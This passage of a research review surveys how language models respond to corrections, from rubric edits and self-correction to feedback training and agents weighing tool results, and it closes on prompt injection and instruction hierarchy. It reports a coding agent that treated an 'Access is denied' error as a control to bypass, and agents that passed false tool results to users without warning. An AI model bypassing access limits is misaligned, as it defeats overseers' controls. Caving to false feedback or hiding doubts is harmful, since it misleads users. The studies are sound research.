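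In one example, Qwen3-8B had to grade a chemistry student's explanation of why each further electron is harder to remove from a silicon atom. The rubric had eight statements to mark true or false, and the grade was the number marked true. The model marked four statements true but gave a grade of 6, so it hadn't followed its own rubric. (Somov and colleagues describe 6 as the grade that the rubric supports, but the rubric they print has only four true items.) The researchers then replaced the model's rubric with the correct one, which had two true statements, and left the question and the student's answer unchanged. When the model filled in the grade again, it gave a 2.

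That correction worked, but many edits didn't. The table shows how often the two largest models made decisions that followed their own structures, and how often their decisions followed the edited ones.

| Task and structure | Llama 3.1 70B, own | Llama 3.1 70B, edited | Qwen3-235B, own | Qwen3-235B, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking chemistry answers, with a rubric | 70% | 77% | 83% | 83% |
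| Checking claims, with a checklist | 81% | 74% | 45% | 12% |
| Checking claims against a table, with a query | 47% | 64% | 66% | 77% |
| Predicting a program's output, with a step-by-step trace | 60% | 47% | 74% | 17% |

These rates combine two kinds of edit. The researchers repaired the model's structure when it was wrong and put an error in when it was right. Only the repairs are valid corrections, and following a planted error is over-acceptance.

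Suppose a program adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the correct trace contains the value 4 and the output is 8. If the researchers change the 4 to a 7, they count 14 as the faithful answer. A model that answers 8 has ignored the edit but given the program's correct output, so Qwen3-235B's 17% is partly due to the model getting the program right.

Most models followed planted errors more often than repairs. Some of that difference may arise because the study gave a model a repair only on items where its own structure was wrong, and those items are probably harder.

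### Could the models have solved the problem with help?

Inability explains some failures. One test in *Feedback Friction* was multiplication under unfamiliar rules, and no solver exceeded 20% accuracy after ten rounds. Jiang and colleagues tried to separate inability from repetition by having two Llama solvers generate 25 answers at each round and discarding any that had already failed. Accuracy rose, so repetition had been holding the solvers back, but it stayed below the target. Some of the remaining failures were probably on problems the solvers couldn't do.

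Yen and colleagues tested more recent models and also found that those with similar ability at a task can differ widely in how well they use feedback. On a set of programming problems, the best and worst of four models were only 10.8 points apart when each had five independent attempts. The gap grew to 51.7 points when the models instead saw details of the tests they had failed. On an instruction-following test, however, feedback shrank the gap from 33.3 points to 6.7.

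Feedback can also help a strong model solve many more tasks than it can alone. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 50% of specialist reasoning tasks within five attempts when given feedback, while no model in the comparison solved more than about 14% with five independent attempts.

Somov and colleagues tested whether models fail to act on corrections to their reasoning because they can't carry out the last step, which is computing a decision from the structure. They gave models a tool that computes the decision once the model passes it the structure. In most cases, this cut the gap between how often models followed their own structure and how often they also followed the edited one to less than 3 points. Somov and colleagues conclude that the models had mostly struggled to carry out the last step themselves.

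But the tool both does the calculation and stops the model from answering straight from the question. For program traces, the second effect is probably the important one. Falcon 3 3B, a small model, followed edited traces 41% of the time, compared with 27% for Qwen3 32B and 17% for Qwen3-235B, which are both much better at code. If difficulty with the last step were the main problem, the models that are better at code should have followed the traces more often.

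### Reasonable doubt

Users' objections aren't always right, and many give the model little information. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, of which only about 4% contained feedback. Much of that feedback was vague, such as "wrong" or "incorrect try again". If a model has good reasons for its answer and the user gives none for objecting, keeping the answer may well be right.

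Somov and colleagues' experiments with stronger instructions are the best test of this explanation. In one version, they told the model that someone might have edited the structure and that it should treat the structure as the ultimate truth. If doubt about the edit were the main problem, that instruction should have fixed it.

The instruction helped several of the larger models considerably when they were checking claims. Qwen3 32B followed edited checklists 84% of the time, up from 60%, and Llama 3.1 70B did so 85% of the time, up from 74%. Doubt therefore seems to explain part of the failure on that task. On program traces, the instruction made little difference to the two largest models. It also made Qwen3-235B almost stop following checklists at all, including its own, which suggests that it disrupted something more basic than trust.

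### Missing practice

Models may copy their earlier answers because they lack practice with corrections, so the two explanations are compatible. Most text is consistent with what came before it, so pretraining rewards a model for predicting consistent text. Single-turn training never penalises the model for repeating a refuted answer. Conversations with users would supply some of the missing examples of correction, but few of them contain feedback.

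The experiments on deleted replies can't test this, since they change the conversation and not the training. Somov and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models on pairs of responses to an edited structure, favouring the response that followed the edit over the one that stuck to the original decision. They measured how often a decision matched both the model's own structure and the edited one. For Qwen3-8B, this rose from 52% to 73% on chemistry marking and from 30% to 37% on program traces. On checking claims it stayed at about 30%, although the model's accuracy at the task rose from 63% to 92%.

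The gains fit the idea that practice helps, but the study didn't train a control copy on the same problems without edits, so some of the improvement may come from extra training on the tasks. The training also rewarded the models for following any edit, including a planted error, so they practiced accepting wrong corrections as well as valid ones.

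## Does practice with feedback make language models easier to correct?

Practice with feedback makes language models easier to correct, at least on mathematics, code and puzzles. In the best experiments, a practised and an unpractised copy of a model do about equally well on their first answers, but the practised copy improves more with each round of feedback. It is harder to tell how much of this extra improvement comes from understanding the feedback, because practice also teaches a model to try something different when an answer has failed.

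### Mistakes that models miss in their own answers

Some of the evidence comes from a test in which nobody corrects the model at all. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, showed 14 open models simple errors, such as the answer 3 to the question "What is 1 + 1?", as well as errors in longer mathematical solutions. In one version, the error was part of the user's message. In the other, Tsui inserted the same error into the model's own reply and let the model carry on writing. The difference between the two is what Tsui calls the blind spot:

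blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Accuracy is how often the model reaches the right final answer despite the error. If a model's accuracy is 80% when the user made the error and 20% when the error is in its own reply, its blind spot is the relative drop, 75%. The average blind spot across the 14 models was 64.5%.

So a model may not correct a mistake even when it is able to. But the two versions differ in what the model would naturally do next, as well as in who seems to have made the error. When a user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, the obvious response is to check the answer, whereas a model that has just "written" a wrong answer can simply stop. This may be why the label matters so much here but mattered little in the video experiments of Suresh and colleagues.

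The blind spot also poorly predicts how models handle their real mistakes. When Tsui presented models' own errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

To explain the blind spot, Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm" in the data that developers use for fine-tuning. In five ordinary datasets, the median example contained none. Tsui also counted them in two large collections of text from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The median example contained 30 such words in one collection and 170 in the other. Reasoning models also have little or no blind spot.

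This is only a rough correlation. Reasoning texts are much longer than ordinary answers, so they would contain more of these words even if models corrected themselves no more often per page.

Two further experiments support this explanation. Adding "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average without any training, so the models already had the ability to correct themselves but weren't using it. Tsui then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning texts. Its blind spot fell from 83% to 9% on the simplest questions, from 97% to 35% on school mathematics, and from 89% to 21% on harder mathematics. Over 98% of the texts had nothing to do with mathematics, so the model seems to have picked up a habit of checking itself.

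That habit isn't quite responsiveness to correction, since nobody objected to anything in the training texts. The experiment shows that a fairly small amount of training data can switch on an ability to fix mistakes, but not that the model would respond better to a user's corrections.

### A mathematical rival

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, explain the blind spot by how errors travel through the network. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal state, and each step of writing passes this disturbance on to the next. Multiplying the matrices that describe these steps gives one matrix, F. Its spectral radius, ρ, is the factor by which a disturbance eventually grows or shrinks each time F acts on it. After five applications, a disturbance grows to about 2.5 times its size if ρ is 1.2 and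 shrinks to about a third if ρ is 0.8. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1.

This explanation partly agrees with Tsui's, because they also claim that training determines ρ. They say that fine-tuning on error-free examples pushes ρ above 1 and reinforcement learning pulls it below 1. They report values of 1.31 and 1.22 for two fine-tuned models, and 0.81 and 0.74 for two models that they class as products of reinforcement learning. But DeepSeek made one of the last two, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, by supervised fine-tuning on another model's reasoning. Its low blind spot therefore fits Tsui's explanation better than theirs.

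The theory has worse problems. Its proof assumes that a user's error enters the network as fixed text and the model's own error enters as a disturbance, but both errors are fixed text in the test the theory is meant to explain.

Petrova and Vejsiu's explanation of why "Wait" works also fails. They say such a word triggers a correction if its effect on the internal state exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). For any model with a blind spot, ρ is at least 1, so this threshold is zero or negative and any word would pass it. They concede that the threshold is "vacuous" in that range. To explain "Wait", they use a ρ of 0.95, but by their own theorem, a model with that ρ has no blind spot to remove.

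### A teacher that knows the answer

Correlations in training data can't show whether practice works, so we need experiments that change the training. Klissarov and colleagues did this with a method called RL2F (reinforcement learning with language feedback). It turns an ordinary problem with a checkable answer into a conversation in which a "student" model earns a reward only if it reaches the right answer within a limited number of turns. After each wrong answer, a "teacher" model reads the attempt alongside the correct solution or the results of software tests, and comments on the mistake without revealing the answer. The student then tries again, with the whole conversation available to it. The teacher can be a copy of the student and doesn't need to be more capable, because it has seen the solution or test results.

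The clearest comparison used Gemma 3 12B, a small open model that doesn't reason at length before answering. Klissarov and colleagues trained one copy with RL2F, one on problems paired with solutions, and one with single-turn reinforcement learning. They trained all three on Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems, and tested them on 500 problems held out from it. The three copies' first answers improved by about the same amount, but the RL2F copy's lead over the other two grew with each round of feedback.

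The equally good first answers suggest that the RL2F copy hadn't simply become better at mathematics, so its later lead must come from what it does after it fails.

Klissarov and colleagues then trained Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model from 2025, on a private set of harder mathematics problems. Practice with feedback still helped this model, although it already criticises and revises its own work and so might have needed less practice. RL2F brought it almost level with the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in using feedback on HardMath2, a test of graduate-level applied mathematics, while single-turn training produced only a slight improvement.

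The skill also transferred to other subjects. The table gives scores on three kinds of problem that the training didn't include. A teacher commented on wrong answers during these tests.

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Flash | After single-turn training | After RL2F |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Linguini (linguistic puzzles) | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |

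The average gain is 7 points, but most of it comes from the linguistic puzzles. Single-turn training did nothing for any of the three.

RL2F also raised scores by about 5 points on average across ten interactive tasks that had no teacher, such as games and conversations about films. Two-thirds of this gain came from two tasks, finding a way through a maze (from 75% to 87.5%) and sorting words into linked groups (from 53% to 72%). On a code-editing task, the score fell from 21.3% to 18.7%.

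These results would be much less interesting if the teacher gave away answers. Klissarov and colleagues checked for leaks by searching the teacher's comments for the answer and by asking another language model to judge them. They found leaks in 0.3% of cases on average, far too few to explain the differences between models. However, they report this figure for tests of existing models. A student that earns rewards from these conversations might learn to get its teacher to reveal more, so the same check on the trained students' conversations would be more reassuring.

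### Social meta-learning

*Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same method as RL2F. Its five authors all worked on RL2F too, and they trained the same Gemma model on problems from the same collection, so the two studies aren't independent. But this paper has better controls, and its main experiments also cover a second model, Qwen3-8B.

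A four-turn lesson contains more of the student's writing than a single answer does, so practised models might do better just because they get more training. To check this, Cook and colleagues gave a single-turn model four times as many attempts at each problem, 32 instead of 8. That model matched the practised model on first answers but fell steadily behind as the conversation went on.

Training on only 2,000 problems was enough to produce this effect. The training conversations lasted at most four turns, but the trained model kept improving for up to ten turns in the test. Using a stronger teacher made a clear difference during the test but very little during training, so a model seems able to learn to use good advice by practising on mediocre advice.

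The type of training mattered more. Cook and colleagues also fine-tuned the student model to imitate its own side of successful conversations it had before training. This worked much less well than reinforcement learning. One likely reason is that imitation gives the model successful examples but never penalises it for ignoring the teacher.

Cook and colleagues showed that, as with RL2F, practice on mathematics improved the use of feedback on code. They also showed that training on 2,000 programming problems improved the use of feedback on mathematics.

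They then tried a different kind of conversation, in which a user reveals a problem one piece at a time and never comments on the model's answers. The table gives accuracy on mathematics problems.

| Training | Whole problem at once | One piece at a time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 62.7% |
| Problems with solutions | 92.5% | 63.3% |
| Single-turn reinforcement learning | 94.4% | 63.7% |
| Imitating successful lessons | 93.2% | 67.1% |
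| Reinforcement learning on lessons | 94.1% | 69.9% |

The model scores lower when it receives a problem in pieces than when it receives the whole problem at once. Practice with feedback recovered about a quarter of that loss. Single-turn training recovered almost none of it, even though it produced the best scores on whole problems.

When the problem is incomplete, the best reply is often a question. Models rarely discovered this by themselves, so Cook and colleagues added a first stage called Q-priming. They replaced some of the student's wrong answers with questions, most often early in the conversation. To produce these questions, they showed the model the solution and asked it to write a question that would help. After this stage and the usual reinforcement learning, the model was more than five times as likely to ask for clarification on incomplete problems, and it guessed much less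 often.

### Reading the feedback or just trying again?

Klissarov and colleagues count a problem as solved if any answer so far has been right. This makes their results ambiguous, because a model's success rate can rise over several rounds even if it ignores the feedback. Suppose two models ignore the feedback, and each has a 20% chance of solving a problem on any fresh attempt. One repeats its first answer every round, so its success rate stays at 20%. The other makes a fresh attempt each round, so its success rate reaches 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, after five rounds and keeps rising.

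Part of RL2F's effect is probably of this kind, because the untrained Gemini model often repeated its answer word for word. A control in which the teacher only said "wrong", or made irrelevant comments, would show how large that part is, but Klissarov and colleagues didn't include one.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that this kind of reward doesn't force a model to read the feedback. The reward would make just as much sense if the feedback were meaningless, and then the best thing for the model to learn would be to ignore it.

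A surprising result in the RL2F paper makes the problem worse. Klissarov and colleagues trained a student both to answer and to predict the teacher's comments. In the test, it played both roles without access to the solution, and it did better than a student with a separate teacher that knew the answer. Apparently much of the improvement over several rounds doesn't require outside information, although learning to write criticism may be a useful skill in itself.

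There is also evidence that practised models do read. Cook and colleagues measured how unlikely a model found the correct answer at each point in a conversation. For a model trained on successful lessons, the correct answer became steadily more likely as comments arrived, while the untrained model showed no clear trend. Extra attempts can't explain that directly, because the measurement doesn't depend on which answer the model happens to give. (Ruling out answers that have already failed would make the right one a little more likely, but on problems with so many possible answers the effect should be small.)

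Results on problems given in pieces support the same conclusion. Practice made models less likely to answer too early, yet their accuracy rose, so they must have made better use of what the user told them.

### Separating the verdict from the explanation

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) report the best numbers on this question in *MulFeRL*, though they were mainly trying to improve first answers. In their method, a model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem. If all eight fail, GPT-4o writes a comment that names the earliest mistake and suggests steps to fix it, without giving the answer. The model then makes eight new attempts with that comment in view. It gets at most two of these feedback rounds.

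In each new attempt, the model sees only the problem and the comment, so it can't copy its last answer. This makes the test cleaner in that respect but less like a real conversation.

Li and colleagues later gave their trained models a single round of feedback, and compared different kinds. The table shows average accuracy on eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning. "Verdict only" feedback just marks the answer right or wrong. "False verdict" feedback is a full comment that treats right answers as wrong and wrong answers as right.

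| Model and training | No feedback | Verdict only | Full comment | False verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, single-turn | 61.2% | 62.7% | 64.8% | 58.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, MulFeRL | 68.4% | 69.1% | 72.1% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, single-turn | 39.6% | 41.4% | 43.8% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MulFeRL | 46.3% | 47.3% | 51.7% | 43.8% |

The practised models score highest in every column, mostly because their first answers are better. Comparing the full comment with the bare verdict shows how much the explanation itself helps, since both come with one more attempt. The explanation raises the single-turn Qwen3 model's score by 2.1 points and the practised one's by 3.0. For Qwen2.5, the gains are 2.4 and 4.4 points.

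Practice seems to help a model use the content of feedback, although the effect is modest. The effect doesn't depend on the slot in the model's reasoning where MulFeRL places the comment. When Li and colleagues trained versions without that slot, the explanation still added about 3 and 4 points.

Versions of MulFeRL that received only verdicts in both training and testing scored 64.4% and 43.1%, compared with 72.1% and 51.7% for versions that received full comments in both. The models trained on full comments kept about half or more of that advantage when they received only verdicts in testing, scoring 69.1% and 47.3%. Explanations during training evidently make a model better at the subject as well as better at using comments.

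### Does more practice help more?

If practice makes models easier to correct, more practice should help more, at least up to a point. Li and colleagues varied the maximum number of feedback rounds in training from zero to five. Accuracy rose quickly with the first few rounds and then levelled off, while raising the maximum kept making each training step slower.

The models answered once, without feedback, so this apparent dose-response curve shows that more practice improves first answers. It doesn't measure whether more practice makes a model easier to correct.

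There is good reason to expect practice with feedback to improve a model's first answers. The usual form of reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same problem and favours those that did better than average. When every attempt fails, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing. A useful comment can turn some of those failures into successes, which gives the model something to learn from. Qwen3-4B averaged 61.3% accuracy after training with no feedback rounds and 68.4% after training with up to two.

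Much of that improvement doesn't require practice with corrections. Li and colleagues spent roughly the same amount on having GPT-4o write text for the model to imitate, and this gave 66.2%.

### Learning from feedback without practising correction

Training on feedback doesn't necessarily give a model practice at being corrected. Song and colleagues, for example, use feedback to train models to answer well the first time, because users often don't want a back-and-forth. They found that ordinary reinforcement learning over two turns improved the second answer but hardly changed the first. One of their methods therefore trains the model to give its corrected second answer straight away, without first receiving the comment. A model trained this way may need fewer corrections, but there is no particular reason to expect it to follow them better.

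Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, go further from correction. They collect a model's answers together with comments on them, then train the model to produce each answer when it sees the comment first. The result is a "feedback-conditional policy", which aims for:

probability of an answer, given the request and the comment ∝ (original probability of the answer) × (probability that the answer would receive the comment)

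Suppose a model writes slow code 90% of the time and fast code 10% of the time. A reviewer calls 5% of the slow programs and 90% of the fast ones "efficient". If the user puts "efficient" in front of the request, slow code gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and fast code gets 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the model now writes fast code two-thirds of the time.

Luo and colleagues report that this matches or beats training with numerical rewards. But if a user writes "this is too slow" as a correction where the praise should go, the model will write slow code, because it has learned to produce the kind of answer that earns such a comment. Users are supposed to enter only the praise they hope to give, so this isn't a flaw in the method, but it does show that a model can see a great deal of criticism in training without learning to act on it.

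### Does truthful feedback teach models to believe false feedback?

Klissarov and colleagues raise sycophancy, the tendency to accept too readily what users say, as an open question about their method. There is good reason to worry, because in RL2F, social meta-learning and MulFeRL, comments arrive only after the model has failed, and the teacher is trying to be truthful. Training would therefore not penalize a student for always giving way, as with the image classifier IntCEM.

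A model that always gives way when users object could abandon many right answers. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and users object to half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, users would object to 10 wrong ones and 8 right ones. If the model always gave way, it would abandon those 8 right answers and still wouldn't fix all 10 wrong ones.

The false verdicts in the MulFeRL experiment directly test whether practice with feedback makes models more vulnerable to bad explanations. Compared with no feedback, they lowered the single-turn models' scores by 2.5 and 1.9 points and the practised models' scores by 2.2 and 2.5. So practice with truthful comments made the models somewhat better at using good explanations without making them clearly more vulnerable to bad ones. False corrections misled IntCEM much more easily.

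A language model has an advantage here because it can check a comment against the problem. In one transcript that Klissarov and colleagues print, the teacher tells the practised Gemini model that a term doesn't belong in its equation. The model at first treats the equation as correct, then tries a different scaling, finds that the term disappears, and concludes that "the user was right". The model worked this out before agreeing, but this is one chosen example with a truthful teacher.

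The MulFeRL result may still overstate how well practised models would resist false feedback in ordinary conversations. Li and colleagues told the model to solve the problem again from scratch and to use the comment "only as hints", which encourages scepticism. Without the special slot for comments, false verdicts lowered the practised models' accuracy somewhat more, by 2.9 and 3.3 points. Average accuracy also doesn't show how often a model gave up a right answer, since some wrong answers become right on a second attempt. And a comment from GPT-4o about a mathematical step puts much less pressure on a model than an annoyed user who insists three times.

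The obvious remedy, as with the image classifiers, is to include some false comments in training. RL2F can't do this in its present form because the conversation ends as soon as the student answers correctly. The teacher would have to object to some correct answers instead of the conversation ending there.

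## Do agents change course when a tool result contradicts them?

Agents often change course when a tool result contradicts them, but they ignore some correct results and accept many wrong ones. Training that protects agents from attackers can also teach them to ignore useful guidance that arrives through a tool.

### How a tool result corrects an agent

An agent works in a loop. The model reads the record of its task so far and writes a call to a tool. The surrounding software runs the call and adds the call and its result to the record. The model then reads the longer record and chooses its next step.

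Suppose a user wants a meeting with Dana on 8 December. The agent asks a calendar tool to create the event for "next Tuesday", and the tool returns an error because it needs the date as 2026-12-08. The agent should retry with the date in that format. If the tool then reports that Dana is busy all day, the agent should suggest another date to the user. Both results are corrections, the first to the call and the second to the plan, even though they come from a tool rather than a person.

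A tool result can also change an agent's behaviour for the worse. *No More, No Less* (Mavali, Pape and colleagues, 2026) cites a case that OpenAI found among its own coding agents. An agent got an "Access is denied" error, which it should have treated as a limit. Instead, it inferred that security controls might be blocking it and tried to bypass them.

### Correct results that models ignore

Xu and colleagues, who described the model that answered 18 after its code had returned 17, used a language model to check more than 32,000 attempts at mathematics problems. The models being checked could run Python code as they reasoned. In 40% to 60% of the wrong attempts, the model's reasoning contradicted a tool result, and in over half of these conflicts the model went with its own reasoning.

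The figure of at least 15% for ignored correct results is a share of errors. If a model gets 80% of problems right, 15% of its errors is only 3% of all problems.

Xu and colleagues worked with models that had learned to use code through reinforcement learning. Some of the tool results the models saw in training must have contradicted their reasoning, but this practice hadn't removed the fault.

The remedy that Xu and colleagues propose, Adaptive Tool Trust Calibration (ATTC), needs no further training. It pauses the model after each call and measures how confident the model was while writing the code:

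confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here p₁ is the highest probability the model gave to any option for the first token (fragment of text) in the code, p₂ is the same for the second, and so on. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.5, the formula gives 0.79, while an ordinary average would give 0.82, because the formula is more sensitive to a single doubtful token. If the confidence reaches a set threshold, ATTC inserts an instruction to accept the result and answer. Otherwise it inserts an instruction to use the result to rethink both the reasoning and the code.

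ATTC raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on the model, but the gains were uneven across tests. One 7-billion-parameter model improved from 30.1% to 46.7% on Minerva, but by no more than 3.3 points on any of the others. Some of the improvement may come from asking the model to rethink, which could help even if the model were no more likely to accept a tool's result than before.

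A bad tool call can produce a wrong result, so models should not always believe their tools. Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, asked seven models each question twice, once using only what they remembered from training and once using only tools. They call a disagreement between the two answers a tool-memory conflict. GPT-4o had such conflicts on 14.1% of questions. This total includes 7.2% of questions where only the tool-based answer was right, 2.7% where only the remembered answer was right, and 4.2% where neither was.

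In a small model based on Llama 3, the tool-based and remembered answers conflicted on 83.2% of questions, and the tool-based answer was right on only 1.2%, compared with 38.1% for the remembered one. The model was probably using its tools badly. These models are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents, but they show why always trusting tools over memory could make a weak model less accurate.

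### Why a failed call can invite a repeat

When a tool returns an error, the model should become less likely to write the same call again. *Feedback That Backfires* tests this with a measure called corrective gain:

corrective gain = log(probability of the failed call, before the failure) − log(probability of the same call, after the failure)

A positive gain means the record of the failure makes a repeat less likely. Gain is measured in nats, the unit that comes from using natural logarithms. A change of 1 nat multiplies or divides a probability by about 2.72, and 2 nats by about 7.4.

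The study covered six small models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. On simulated office tasks, their average corrective gain was −17.4 nats, so recording the failure made the same call more likely. The call's probability rose by a factor of about 35 million, which is possible because the chance of writing any exact string of text is tiny to begin with. The increase per token was about 1 nat, or a factor of 2.8.

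Two other measurements are easier to interpret. Among four possible calls, including the correct one, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 6% before the failure to 54% after it. When the models always wrote the most likely next token, they wrote the failed call exactly on 19% of items after the failure and on none before it. The rate after the failure ranged from 0% for two models to 43% for the smallest.

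The record contains both the failed call and the error message, and either could be responsible. To separate them, the study replaced the error message with "Call recorded.", which reveals nothing about whether the call worked. This splits the corrective gain in two:

−(corrective gain) = effect of seeing the failed call again + effect of reading the error message

Seeing the call again accounted for about 14.5 nats, or 83% of the total. The error message added just under 3 nats, also toward repeating the call, perhaps because it names the tool and the faulty argument again. On a second set of tasks, repairing Python programs, the error message made a repeat slightly less likely, but seeing the failed program again had a far larger effect. The models therefore seem to copy text already in their context, much as language models copy their earlier answers in conversation.

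One limitation of these measurements is that the models didn't make the failed calls themselves. The study added typical mistakes to correct calls so that every model would face the same failures. In a further test, a model with half a billion parameters made its own mistakes while working freely on 24 tasks. The table shows the results for different ways of handling a failure.

| What happens after a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed actions that exactly repeat an earlier failure |
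|---|---|---|
| The record keeps the call and the error message | 42% | 31% |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% |
| The software deletes the failed call and the error | 33% | 80% |
| A short description of the failure replaces the call | 33% | 16% |
| The record keeps both, but the software blocks exact repeats | 42% | 8% |

Deleting the failure caused the most repetition, because it restored the exact record that had led to the mistake. Given the same record, a model that always picks the most likely text will make the same mistake again. Deleting a model's earlier replies helped in the conversation experiments, but there the user's later messages remained and supplied new information.

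Blocking exact repeats nearly eliminated them, but this model solved no additional tasks because it often couldn't find a useful alternative. The instruction not to repeat calls had no clear effect on repetition, yet the model solved more tasks with it, and the study's results don't explain why.

These results all come from very small models. Within each model family, the larger version copied less, and the researchers warn against extrapolating to models many times the size. Larger models seem to repeat themselves less. Two of the larger models that Yen and colleagues tested on coding never repeated a failed answer.

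### Wrong results that agents accept

Agents with much larger models often make the opposite mistake and trust tool results that are wrong. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models three tools and secretly changed what the tools returned. The tools were a web search, a second language model that summarised documents, and a program that ran code. For a question about the current German chancellor, for example, the search results might name Olaf Scholz, who no longer holds the office.

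The adoption rate is how often the false content ends up in the agent's final answer. The override rate is the same measure, but only for questions the model usually gets right without the tool. The table gives averages for plausible errors.

| Tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Second language model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Some agents accepted even glaring errors. They adopted the false answer 12.6% of the time when the search results gave "11" as the chancellor or made a similar substitution, and 24.5% of the time when the code returned a number wrong by a factor of two or more. Yang and colleagues also ran part of the search test, with plausible errors, on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. All four adopted the false answer about half the time, with override rates of 33% to 40%.

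Accepting the false answer can be reasonable. Yang and colleagues rewrote the search results to support it, and did the same if the agent searched again. An agent that remembers one chancellor and finds several sources naming another may reasonably conclude that its memory is out of date. But memory can't be out of date about facts that never change. All 14 models could correctly name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after receiving the altered results. Override rates were above one half even for questions about unchanging facts.

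Adopting a wrong arithmetic result is even harder to excuse, because the models solved 85.3% of these problems without running code. Six models adopted the wrong number 40.2% of the time when it came from the code tool, but only 1.8% of the time when the user supplied the same output. For search results and summaries, the rates were similar whether the tool or the user supplied them. The model also had no tool to call when the user supplied the output, so trust in the source may not fully explain the gap.

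Agents sometimes accept a wrong result after noticing the problem. Yang and colleagues read the reasoning of two Qwen models in runs where the models gave the user a wrong number from the code tool. One model mentioned a conflict in 88% of these runs and stated the correct value in 73%, while the other did so in 96% and 64%. Across all 14 models in the study, only 4.2% of the final answers that passed on false search or code results warned the user about them.

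*Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez et al., 2026) found something similar in longer tasks. Agents mentioned the conflicting answers most in the first tenth of a run, but often failed to resolve the conflict later or to express uncertainty when their final answer was wrong. Sun and colleagues point out that scoring an agent only on its final answer gives it no credit for reporting a conflict. Training that uses the same kind of score won't teach agents to report conflicts.

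### Can instructions or training improve an agent's judgement?

Yang and colleagues tried three instructions on six models. The table shows how often the models adopted wrong search results and how accurate they were when the results were correct.

| Instruction | Wrong search results adopted | Accuracy with correct search results | Wrong code results adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 94.2% | 40.2% |
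| Compare results with what you know | 67.6% | 90.9% | 31.2% |
| Check conflicting results with more tool calls | 70.0% | 94.2% | 30.4% |
| Report conflicts to the user | 72.0% | 93.3% | 38.6% |

Each instruction helped a little. Asking models to compare results with their own knowledge reduced adoption most for search, but it also made them doubt correct results. Asking them to check with more tool calls avoided that drawback. Labelling search results as low-reliability reduced adoption by a similar amount, to 70.3%. Sun and colleagues found a comparable trade-off, in which an instruction that made agents more open about uncertainty often made them less accurate.

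The training experiments are more relevant to the effect of practice because they included wrong corrections, whereas the image classifiers and feedback methods such as RL2F were trained almost entirely with truthful ones. Yang and colleagues trained three models on search questions in several ways. One was fine-tuning on successful attempts, including some that had resisted a false result. Another was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which compared pairs of replies to the same false result and favoured the one that resisted it. The third was reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers whether the search results were true or false. The table shows how often each model adopted false search results after training.

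| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 83.1% | 78.6% | 78.4% | 80.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.8% | 78.6% | 67.4% | 71.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 67.2% | 71.6% | 66.1% | 68.1% |

The best method reduced adoption by less than five points, and two of the three methods made results worse for two of the models. So adding wrong corrections to practice isn't enough by itself.

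This may be especially hard to learn in search. If every result supports the same plausible falsehood, the model can check it only against its own memory, and the 14 models in the main test could recall the right answer to only about half of these questions. But the high override rates show that the models had plenty of room to improve on the questions they could answer from memory.

Code might be a better place for models to practise judging tool results. Yang and colleagues trained probes on three models' internal activations, and the probes could tell correct code results from altered ones almost perfectly, so the models contained the information needed to reject a wrong number. Pushing the activations in the direction associated with altered results generally made the models adopt fewer altered results, but a strong push lowered accuracy even when the results were correct.

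### When a person's correction arrives as a tool result

Suppose a user tells an agent to send a report today, then writes "hold until Monday" at the top of the file. The agent sees the note only when it opens the file, so the correction arrives as a tool result. An attacker could plant the same sentence in an email or on a web page. This is called prompt injection, and developers train models to resist it.

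OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the order of priority that its models learn: system, developer, user, tool. The system message comes from the company that provides the model. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule in terms of sets. The model begins with all possible responses, B, and takes each source in order, starting with the highest. If C is the set of responses that satisfy that source's instructions, then

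new B = B ∩ C, if any response is in both sets; otherwise B stays the same

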